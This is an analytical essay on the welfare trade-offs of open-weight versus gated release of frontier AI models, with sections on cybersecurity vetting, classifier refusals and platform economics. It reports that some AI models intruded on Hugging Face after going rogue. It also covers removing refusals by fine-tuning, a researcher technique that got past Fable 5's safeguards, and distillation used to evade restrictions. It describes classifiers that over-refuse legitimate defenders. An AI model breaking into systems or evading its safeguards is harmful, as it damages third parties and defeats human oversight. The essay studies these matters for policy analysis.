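# Open-Weight versus Gated Release of Frontier AI Models: Welfare and Third-Party Harm

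## Open weights, gated access and the dispute over them

A large AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model text, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to improve the guess. The weights are then fixed, and a computer produces the model's answer by running an input through them, so anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed, puts the cost of producing that file at hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), though copying it costs almost nothing.

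The company that trained a model, its developer, can release it with open weights, publishing the weights file so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Or it can offer gated access, keeping the model on its own servers or giving it only to recipients it approves, on terms it can enforce and withdraw.

Published models are usually not open source, though many people call them that. Open-source software comes with everything needed to rebuild it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that most AI developers who publish weights withhold the training data and much of the code, so people who download a model can run and alter it but cannot rebuild it.

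### What a download permits

A hospital that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. It can also fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) to write medical notes well, at a small fraction of the original training cost, and pass copies on. Someone else can use fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adds that the developer cannot take back copies already made and by default does not see what people do with them.

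A hosted interface permits much less than open weights do. The customer sends a request and receives an answer. The provider sees the request and can decline it, close the account or repair a flaw for every user at once. It can also raise the price or retire the model. Kapoor and colleagues complain that such retirements have made published research impossible to repeat. Some providers let customers fine-tune through the interface, within limits the provider chooses.

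But publishing the weights does not mean everyone can run the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that in early 2025, running DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, on one's own machines took eight Nvidia H200 chips at about $32,000 each, or $256,000 before servers and electricity. Through a hosted interface, the same model cost $1.10 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output. Models have grown since. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, fill 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* by the software developer Willison (2026). If running the model takes another 20% of memory, as *Beyond Release* assumes, K3 needs fourteen H200s, which would cost nearly $450,000 at the early-2025 price.

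So most users of a very large open-weight model probably reach it the way they reach a closed one, through a company that hosts it and charges by the token. What changes is that they can pick the host. Seven were already offering K3 on the day the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens in and $15 out. A choice of hosts had not yet made the model cheaper. (Moonshot's licence may have something to do with this. A hosting business whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot.)

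### The range of release options

Open and gated are the two ends of a longer scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, divided it into six levels of access, and Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with more detail at the open end. Merged, the two look like this:

| Who gets what | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Everything | Flamingo (Google) |
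| Approved recipients | Choose them, and cut them off if the model stays hosted | Models for registered security organisations |
| The public, through an app | Watch, refuse, update, withdraw | Midjourney |
| The public, through a programming interface | The same, even where customers may fine-tune | Claude 4, GPT-5 |
| Anyone, as downloadable weights | Set licence terms and try to enforce them | Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1 |
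| Anyone, with data and code, under use restrictions | The same | BLOOM |
| Anyone, with data and code, unrestricted | Nothing | GPT-J |

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register to use the models that are best at exploiting software flaws. This places both companies in the second row for those models. Approval works less well when recipients get the weights. Solaiman calls gated downloads unreliable because people share files with colleagues, and cites the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its developer meant to start with hosted access and publish the weights later, but they leaked after twelve days.

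Solaiman also counts staged release as a level, but it seems better to think of it as a path, since a developer that releases in stages moves down the table over time. The developer can easily reverse these moves until it publishes the weights, but after that it cannot reverse them at all. Publishing the data and code as well helps researchers a good deal but gives up little further control. This is the case for treating open and closed as a dichotomy, as Kapoor and colleagues do while calling it "reductive, but useful".

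### Welfare, harm and what would have happened anyway

Economists compare the two regimes by welfare, the sum of everyone's gains minus all costs. Suppose a clinic values a note-taking tool at $1,000 a month and the computing needed to run it costs $200. Welfare rises by $800 whether the clinic pays $300 or $900, because the payment is the clinic's loss and the seller's gain. At $1,100 the clinic does not buy the tool, and the $800 gain is lost. In this simple case, a high price lowers welfare only by preventing purchases. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a formal model of release decisions, ranks policies by a total of this kind, which does not account for who gets the gains.

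A comparison of open and gated release has to include third-party harm, the damage to people who neither supply the model nor use it. Solaiman and colleagues mention that people, including minors, have used applications built on image generators to make intimate pictures of others without their consent. The people pictured took no part in any transaction, and neither the developer nor the user pays for the damage unless a law makes them.

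The harm that counts against releasing a model is its marginal risk, meaning the harm that the release adds to what would happen anyway. If a gang can already write 900 convincing scam letters a day with a search engine and a closed chatbot, and a newly published model lets it write 1,000, the marginal risk is the extra 100 letters a day. Kapoor and colleagues built their framework on this comparison, and found in 2024 that research on most kinds of misuse had not made it properly. One weakness of the comparison, as Bengio and colleagues point out, is that small increases add up. If ten releases each add 100 letters to the daily total, together they add 1,000, even though no single increase looks alarming.

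A substitute is another way to get an equivalent capability. It can be a rival's model or a stolen copy, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. If a company withholds a model in March and a rival publishes an equally good one in April, withholding delays access to that capability by a month. The actual interval is longer. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, rated an open-weight model from June 2026 about as capable as a closed one from December 2025.

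### Release choices since 2019

Until 2019 developers of language models mostly published them. Solaiman places the turn at GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced on 14 February of that year. In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) the company said it was withholding the model over "malicious applications", and published a much smaller one instead. In May it recast the decision as a staged release of larger and larger versions. The first had 8% of the full model's size and a later one about a quarter, by MIT Technology Review's account. The full version, with 1.5 billion weights, followed nine months after the announcement. By then others had released larger language models, as OpenAI acknowledged, but it kept to the schedule to give the field a complete test case. (Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, almost 1,900 times as many.)

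Meta became the best-known American publisher of weights with its Llama models. In early 2023 it offered the first version only to approved researchers, but copies soon circulated on file-sharing networks. Kapoor and colleagues cite this as proof that restrictions on who may download weights are hard to enforce. Restrictions on use have also been hard to enforce. Meta published later versions under a licence that forbids military use, but Özcan and colleagues report allegations that people used them for Chinese military purposes.

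In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. In August OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before releasing them, OpenAI fine-tuned them as an attacker might and reported that the fine-tuned versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

Meta switched to a closed release when it introduced Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, and its shares rose 6%, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised to add open models to the same family. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model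 on the market. Meta thus changed course twice in about four months, which makes it hard to read these choices as matters of principle.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, when businesses were increasingly questioning what they paid for models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). A month later Z.ai, another Chinese developer, launched GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks. The model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.ai wanted time to test it and to give selected security partners access first. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modify or use the model after publication (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The weights are now public, and Z.ai's page for the model on the repository Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, lists 410,074 downloads in a month, 37 compressed copies and three fine-tuned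 ones.

### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 alarmed Washington as well as Silicon Valley. Within days, the press reported that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. On 24 July, twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, responded with a three-page letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August.

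The signatories first argue that open weights bring economic benefits. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on a strong model without training one or paying frontier prices for routine work. Competition spreads from model developers to chips, cloud services and applications, and customers no longer depend on a single supplier. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since released weights cannot be recalled and modified versions are hard to trace. But they hold that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, that outside researchers find flaws a closed company would miss, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to treat distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as a normal technique unless someone does it unlawfully.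 The letter offers no figures and cites no studies to support these arguments.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. His company had not signed, and critics had accused it of wanting a ban. In the statement, which Anthropic published, he denies ever having advocated one. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them. Economists use the term for things that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. Open weights fit this definition rather well, but so do the weights of a dangerous model, which nobody can keep from attackers once they are released.

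Amodei accepts that open weights widen access, give customers control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He rejects the claims that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defence takes years. He argues that a ban on use by American businesses would not address that danger, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the source of it.

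His larger worry is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful models, whether or not they publish them. He therefore wants tighter controls on chips sold to China and action against industrial-scale distillation. To reduce misuse, he wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

Neither side defends a ban on open weights. They disagree about whether open weights make AI safer or less safe, and Amodei would use testing to decide. The effect of mandatory testing depends largely on what happens to models that fail. If hosted models pass because their providers can monitor users, and open models fail because nobody can monitor theirs, mandatory testing would restrict open release even without a formal ban.

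Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when people run more models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed, and Dell likewise sells more servers. The longer list of signatories in the August copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Amazon and CoreWeave, which rent out computing power. Anthropic sells access to models that only it can supply, and was preparing to offer its shares to the public. Cheap open substitutes threaten its margins. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei concedes that a ban would have shielded companies like his from competition, but says that this was never his goal. His other proposals also affect both companies'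 businesses, since action against distillation protects what Anthropic sells and chip controls prevent Nvidia from selling to some customers.

Commercial interest does not fully predict a company's position. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, though Meta may be an exception because its Muse Spark is still closed. Yet Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed over the following weekend. An argument that serves a company's commercial interest may also still be right. Each side's claims need independent evidence about who gains and who bears the harm when a developer publishes its weights or keeps them.

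## How gated access screens, monitors and excludes users

Each control that a provider keeps over a hosted model can prevent some harm to outsiders but also turns away some people who meant no harm. This is especially awkward in cybersecurity, where a request to find a flaw in server software and prove it can be exploited may come from the firm that maintains the software or from someone planning an attack.

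Anthropic has published fairly detailed rules for this field. It offers its most capable model in two versions. Claude Fable has strict safeguards and is generally available, while Claude Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to users Anthropic has vetted.

### From application to withdrawal

The provider first decides who is eligible to apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers. Individuals can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as investigating break-ins and analysing malicious software. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission, and it allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and the US government takes part in the review. These rules keep the most dangerous abilities from anonymous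 attackers, but also from skilled freelance testers and from a testing firm founded six months ago, unless the firm has a recognised credential such as an accreditation.

Verification then ties the account to a real person or company. An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. These checks make it harder for someone Anthropic has expelled to return under another name. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though Red Team decisions currently take longer. Two days is quick for a background check but too slow for a company that needs help the day it discovers a break-in.

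Members accept terms that forbid activities such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks. A criminal would ignore these terms, so they mainly give Anthropic grounds for expelling people. The limits on resale probably prevent more misuse. By default, members may use the model only on their own organisation's systems. A security firm needs separate approval to work for clients, and Anthropic does not yet approve any product that lets clients prompt the model themselves. These limits stop a vetted firm from passing access on to unvetted ones, but they also exclude start-ups that want to sell customers a security assistant they can talk to.

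Price is also a term of access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Mythos Preview, the first model of the line, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those rates, a user who submits 20 million tokens of code and gets 2 million back would pay $750. A gang expecting a large ransom can afford that more easily than a volunteer who maintains a free software library. Anthropic initially set aside up to $100 million in credits for defenders and added another $35 million for open-source security in August.

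The provider of a gated model can monitor how people use it. Some attacks can be detected only across many requests that each look harmless, so Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* admits that this "carries real costs for us with customers". Hospitals and banks whose rules forbid leaving records with an outside company are the obvious customers to lose. Anthropic exempts some organisations and plans to let others store the data in cloud systems they control.

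Refusal affects far more people than vetting does, because it applies to the general public too. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and stop those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that these safeguards "block most cyber work" on the company's generally available models. Anthropic sets them to stop some requests it believes are harmless, to be surer of catching the harmful ones.

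The rarer attackers are, the more harmless requests a classifier blocks for each harmful one. If 100 of a million security requests come from attackers, a classifier that catches 99% of those and wrongly stops 5% of the rest will block 99 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. Vetting helps because attackers should be rarer still among people who have shown a passport and described their work, so a provider can set the classifier more loosely for them.

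Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, so it can cut off an attacker in the middle of an attack. But honest users can lose access through a clerical mistake. On Anthropic's developer platform, a team that exceeds its tier's user limit loses its special access until it is back under the limit. Every administrator counts as a user, so a team with a 75-user limit can lose access by adding one administrator too many.

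Providers also update their safeguards when someone finds a way around them. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier now blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Some programming requests that used to work may therefore now fail.

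Since August, Anthropic has also tried limiting what the model gives out rather than who may use it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner, Claude Security, that runs Mythos 5 over a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer never prompts Mythos directly. Companies outside the vetting programme can use the scanner, but it is little use to a tester who needs a working exploit to show that a flaw matters. The list would also help an attacker who scanned someone else's code, so the scanner's safety depends largely on customers scanning only their own.

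### Project Glasswing

Much of this system grew out of Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 that it did not plan to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The company judged that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level before long and had no safeguards it trusted to prevent misuse. It therefore set up Project Glasswing, a defender-first window in which selected defenders could use the model before anyone else had one like it.

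Project Glasswing's eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June, in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way protects many people for each organisation admitted, but small organisations get access last. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, while about 200 organisations were in the programme or about to join it.

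In an update of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity after about a month. By October, the count of verified flaws of all severities for April to July had reached at least 129,000, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). That figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times as large.

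Nobody has published a total for how many of these flaws are now fixed, and the partial counts differ greatly depending on who maintains the code. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version while testing Mythos Preview. Open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers, have been much slower to fix flaws. By late May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 such projects. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those it rated severe and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were severe. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 severe flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

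Part of Anthropic's explanation was that maintainers customarily have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. This was reasonable in May, but it does not explain the November figures. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings and 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of open-source findings as of 2 November. The ledger had grown by nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since early September.

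Dividing one number by the other gives 0.6%, which understates how often reported flaws get fixed. The ledger includes duplicates and withdrawn findings, and Anthropic warned in May that it was probably missing patches that maintainers made without announcing them. VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws and so also has a stake in this market, traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. But even if the true number of fixes were several times higher than the ledger shows, most of the findings would still be unfixed.

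VulnCheck also reports that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It may be, but the number would also probably be low if defenders were fixing the important flaws first, so it is weak evidence either way.

Finding a flaw helps people outside the programme only after somebody fixes it and users install the fix. In October Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, had complained earlier that the company was asking the public to trust figures without releasing the details behind them. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic argues, fairly, that publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. But outsiders also have no access to the model, so they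 cannot repeat the tests.

### A general release, and eighteen days without it

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release such a model generally, but it released one on 9 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and Fable's classifiers pass blocked requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

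In the company's early data, reported by Fortune (2026), at least 95% of sessions ran without any fallback. This figure doesn't measure how often the classifiers interrupt security work, because most people never ask a model about software exploits. If 3% of sessions concerned security and the classifiers interrupted every one, the overall figure could still be above 95%.

Three days after the launch, the US government barred all foreign nationals from both models because it had learned of the Amazon researchers' technique. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody. It then tested the technique on other models. Many less capable ones could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the one exploit in the report. If that is right, the bypass carried almost no marginal risk, though Anthropic was not a neutral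 judge of its own product. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day with the new classifier.

### Gates at OpenAI and Z.ai

OpenAI also requires registration and has a separate model for security work, GPT-5.5-Cyber. In June OpenAI made it more permissive and more capable, and it outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Providers that compete for the same vetted customers have a reason to refuse fewer of those customers' requests. Fewer refusals help honest security teams but put outsiders at greater risk if the vetting is poor.

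Z.ai gave its security partners only two weeks with GLM-5.3 in August before it published the weights. Anthropic found that a severe flaw discovered by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to patch, so Z.ai's partners had time for about one round of repairs. Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen describe the launch as a deliberate challenge to Mythos. Z.ai argued that a few closed providers shouldn't control advanced defensive tools, and that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have them too. It added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave these out.

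The model also scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, Axios reported. That put it ahead of Fable 5 four months after Glasswing began. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, but the gap closed sooner, at least on this benchmark.

### What gets past a gate

If someone steals the weights, none of the controls above apply to the copy. An approved customer can also lend or resell an account. The provider then still sees the requests but links them to the wrong person. Anthropic's user limits make lending and reselling harder, as does its rule that members replace their access keys at least every seven days.

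Through distillation, a rival developer can reproduce part of what a hosted model can do without theft or help from a dishonest member. The developer sends the model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists distillation and access bought through intermediaries among the ways a well-funded adversary can get around a restriction.

It is unclear how much capability leaks through distillation. According to a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, models distilled without permission do not match the full performance of the original, though they can look comparable on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. But a good score does not show how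 much of a model's ability came from distillation, since its developer may also have trained it well in other ways. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Fable 5 does not answer requests that its classifiers flag as distillation. Such classifiers could also flag a researcher who sends thousands of varied questions to test a model.

### The defenders whom the safeguards refused

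In July 2026 automated AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company that runs the model repository. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's security team first tried to analyze the attack logs with frontier models through commercial interfaces. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that model's cyber abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The team therefore needed a fairly good model that did not block the requests, but not the strongest one available.

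Hugging Face did not initially know whether the attacker was using a hosted or an open-weight model. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the intruders were two of its own models (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). OpenAI said the models had gone rogue. Screening customers could not have prevented this harm, because no customer was involved.

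The case shows that safeguards can fail a defender during a real attack, but not how often they do. Calculating a refusal rate requires the number of legitimate requests defenders made and the number refused, and Hugging Face published neither. It also did not name the providers or say whether its team had applied for vetted access, which might have loosened the safeguards. Fortune (2026) mentions one unnamed model, while Hugging Face's account refers to more than one model and provider. The task was also unusual, since few defenders paste so much live attack code into a model at once. Teams whose requests are accepted have no reason to write about them, so the published cases will tend to be failures. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open weights, though that does not make its account wrong.

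Measuring the error rate would not be very hard. Someone could collect several hundred real tasks from security teams, mix in harmful requests that resemble them, and submit them all to each provider with and without vetted access. They could then count how many legitimate tasks were refused and how many harmful requests were answered. They would have to repeat the test regularly because providers keep changing their classifiers.

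### Depending on the provider

Gated access has drawbacks even for customers whom the provider never refuses. The logs at Hugging Face referred to passwords and other credentials, which stayed inside the company because the team used its own machines. Using a hosted model would have meant sending them to another firm during a break-in. A security company that builds on Mythos also relies on a supplier that sells a competing scanner.

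Gated access can end suddenly, as it did in the June suspension. The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and the company had to disable the models at once. Customers who had built their work around Fable 5 went without it for 18 days, though most could presumably use Anthropic's older models, which stayed available.

Price also excludes people, but less visibly. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens, which is more than three times what Moonshot charges for Kimi K3 and about twice the price of Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 costs roughly half as much to run as Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), which would make it about a quarter of the price of Fable 5.

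Customers can lose access because of their nationality, even when they have done nothing wrong. The June order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Access to Mythos 5 began to return on 26 June, starting with a set of US organisations. Four days later, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for international partners. A European grid operator that wants Specialized Access today has to go through a review involving the US government.

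Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident" on their own infrastructure, as quoted by SC Media. This seems sensible for any organisation that can afford the hardware. It also means that some of the people gated access is supposed to protect will want open weights as a backup.

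## The model developer as a platform between users and application developers

Unlike Hugging Face's security team, which only wanted to use a model, many customers want to build on one. They adapt it into a product, such as a tool that writes a clinic's medical notes, and sell it to people who may never deal with the company that trained the model. Gated access makes it harder for these application developers to start a business by adding a fee and some paperwork, so some businesses won't start. That loss has to be weighed against the harm that gating prevents. Economists worked out much of how to do this before large language models existed, mostly by studying games consoles, payment cards and operating systems.

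### Two groups that attract each other

People buy a games console if it has good games, and studios write games for consoles that many people own. *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2002) calls a market like this two-sided, meaning that a platform serves two groups and each gains when the other grows. Individual members of either group have no reason to consider how their joining benefits the other group. Someone who buys a console, for example, makes it slightly more attractive to every studio but earns nothing for doing so.

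The platform's owner can make up for this with its prices. Suppose a company sells a million consoles at $300, which is exactly what they cost to make, and collects a $10 royalty on each game. If every owner buys eight games, the company earns $80m. It then cuts the price to $270 and sells 1.8 million. It loses $30 on each console but still collects $80 in royalties from each owner, so it earns $90m. If the larger audience attracts enough new games that each owner buys nine, it earns $108m. These numbers are made up, but Sony did sell the PlayStation below cost and earn the money back from royalties.

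Rochet and Tirole worked out how a platform should split its charge between the two groups. In their basic model, a transaction costs the platform *c*, and it charges the buyer *b* and the seller *s*. A share *B* of buyers and a share *S* of sellers accept those prices. A transaction needs one of each, so profit is (*b* + *s* − *c*) × *B* × *S*. For any given total price, profit is highest when an extra dollar would drive away the same percentage of each group. If an extra dollar would drive away 10% of gamers but only 2% of studios, moving a dollar of the charge from gamers to studios raises the number of transactions by about 8%. The platform should keep shifting the charge until the percentages are equal, and by then one group may be paying nothing.

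The group that pays varies by market. Newspapers have mostly charged advertisers and treated readers as a loss leader. Microsoft earned its money on Windows from users and spent heavily on helping developers. IBM, whose OS/2 competed with Windows, saw developers as a source of profit and charged about $600 for its developer kits. Most observers think Microsoft's choice helped Windows beat OS/2.

A planner maximizing welfare would also count each new member's value to the other side. Even so, Rochet and Tirole found no obvious bias in how private platforms divide the charge between the two sides, and with linear demand the division matches the planner's. In their model, a monopoly's error is to set the total charge too high. But their measure of welfare covers only the two sides, so it omits harm to anyone else.

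### Is a model developer a platform?

A model developer is in some ways a platform between users and application developers. Publishing weights makes the model itself free for application developers, much as a newspaper might be free to readers, and the company then has to earn its money elsewhere. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* that Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models and charges businesses that want it to host and run them.

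A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the ability to meter use. Nintendo put a chip in its console that rejected any cartridge without a matching chip, which made it hard for a studio to sell games without paying. The provider of a hosted model has similar control because every request passes through its servers, whereas a downloaded model can run without contacting them.

In other ways a model developer looks more like an ordinary supplier. Rochet and Tirole (2005) later proposed a strict test in *Two-Sided Markets*. A market is two-sided if moving part of a fixed total charge from one side to the other changes the number of transactions. If the number stays the same, the market is one-sided, however many groups are involved. A sales tax is the standard example of a one-sided charge. It does not matter whether the shop or the customer pays it, because the shop's price adjusts.

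Suppose a note-taking application costs clinics $300 a month. The model developer raises the application's token bill by $10 per clinic and sends each clinic a $10 rebate. The application developer can then raise its price to $310, so that no one's net payment changes. By this test, per-use charges for a model are close to one-sided.

Compliance costs that don't vary with sales differ from those that do because a business has to pay them before it knows whether it will have any customers, and it can't recover them through the price of a product it never launches. They affect which businesses enter the market, so the worked example below treats them as fixed sums.

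Users and application developers also attract each other less strongly than players and game developers do on consoles. Cursor, a programming tool, combines models from several developers, according to Xu and colleagues. A new Cursor customer therefore makes Cursor more valuable without necessarily making any one of those models more attractive to other application developers. The attraction is probably strongest when a company has a popular application of its own, through which outside developers can reach its existing users.

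### Opening the technology or keeping control of it

A platform's owner also has to decide how much of its technology to give away. *Innovation, Openness, and Platform Control* (Parker and Van Alstyne, 2018) models this choice. The owner can sell its whole platform, or open part of it to outside developers and give up the revenue from that part. Developers use the open part to build applications, with diminishing returns, and the owner takes half of what they earn.

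A one-round version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the platform would sell for $100m. If the owner opens technology worth *x* million dollars, developers make applications worth 20√*x* million, and the owner's profit in millions is 100 − *x* + 10√*x*. The owner does best by opening a quarter of the platform, which earns $125m. Opening nothing or everything earns $100m.

A planner would open all of the technology. The revenue the owner gives up is a gain to whoever gets the technology free, so it is not a loss to society. The planner maximizes the total, 100 + 20√*x*, which is $200m at the owner's choice and $300m with everything open. Parker and Van Alstyne prove a more general version, with two rounds of innovation and costs for developers. The owner opens too little because it gets only part of the value developers create. The larger its share, the closer it comes to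 the planner's choice.

Their welfare total, like Rochet and Tirole's, includes no harm to outsiders. Adding such harm to the one-round version can reverse the result. If every $1m of opened technology causes $2m of damage to third parties, the planner wants to open exactly a quarter of the technology, just as the owner does. If the damage is greater, the owner opens too much. The theorem that private firms are too closed therefore depends on the technology being fairly harmless, which was a reasonable assumption for most of the software the authors had in mind.

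Control can also have benefits. Atari did not lock out or check the games that other companies wrote for its 2600 console. Firms from outside the industry, including Quaker Oats and a dog-food brand, released poor ones, and Parker and Van Alstyne trace the industry's crash of 1983 to this. Bad games mostly hurt the people who bought them and, through them, Atari, so Atari had good reason to regret its policy. But when someone uses a model to defraud a stranger, the model developer may bear none of the harm.

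Parker and Van Alstyne also argue that developers themselves may want an owner in control. In their model, developers who build on an open standard that nobody runs don't share their improvements, because each earns more by keeping its own closed, even though each would gain if all the others shared. An owner that requires everyone to share can leave them all better off if there are enough developers. With the diminishing returns in the example above, four are enough.

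This would be bad for open weights, since a business that fine-tunes a published model can usually keep the result private. Many people do share their versions, and Xu and colleagues cite Hugging Face's count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models. But hobbyists and universities may publish for reasons other than profit, and nobody knows how many improved versions companies have kept private.

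### What happened with handheld computers

The best evidence on how much control matters comes from an older industry, handheld computing. *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* (Boudreau, 2010) studied 21 systems from 1990 to 2004 and separated two policies that people tend to lump together as openness. A platform owner can grant access, letting independent firms build devices for its operating system while it keeps control of the system, or it can go further and give up that control.

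Giving independent hardware firms more access sped up the development of new devices by as much as five times, depending on how much access the platform owner gave and how. Giving up control as well produced a further increase about a tenth as large. For example, if a platform got two new devices a year, wider access might raise that to ten, and giving up control might add about one more.

These estimates come from a small number of systems whose owners chose their own policies. An owner may have opened its system because it expected a lot of interest from hardware firms, and some of the new devices might have come anyway. Still, a tenfold difference is large enough that the ranking of the two policies is probably right for this industry.

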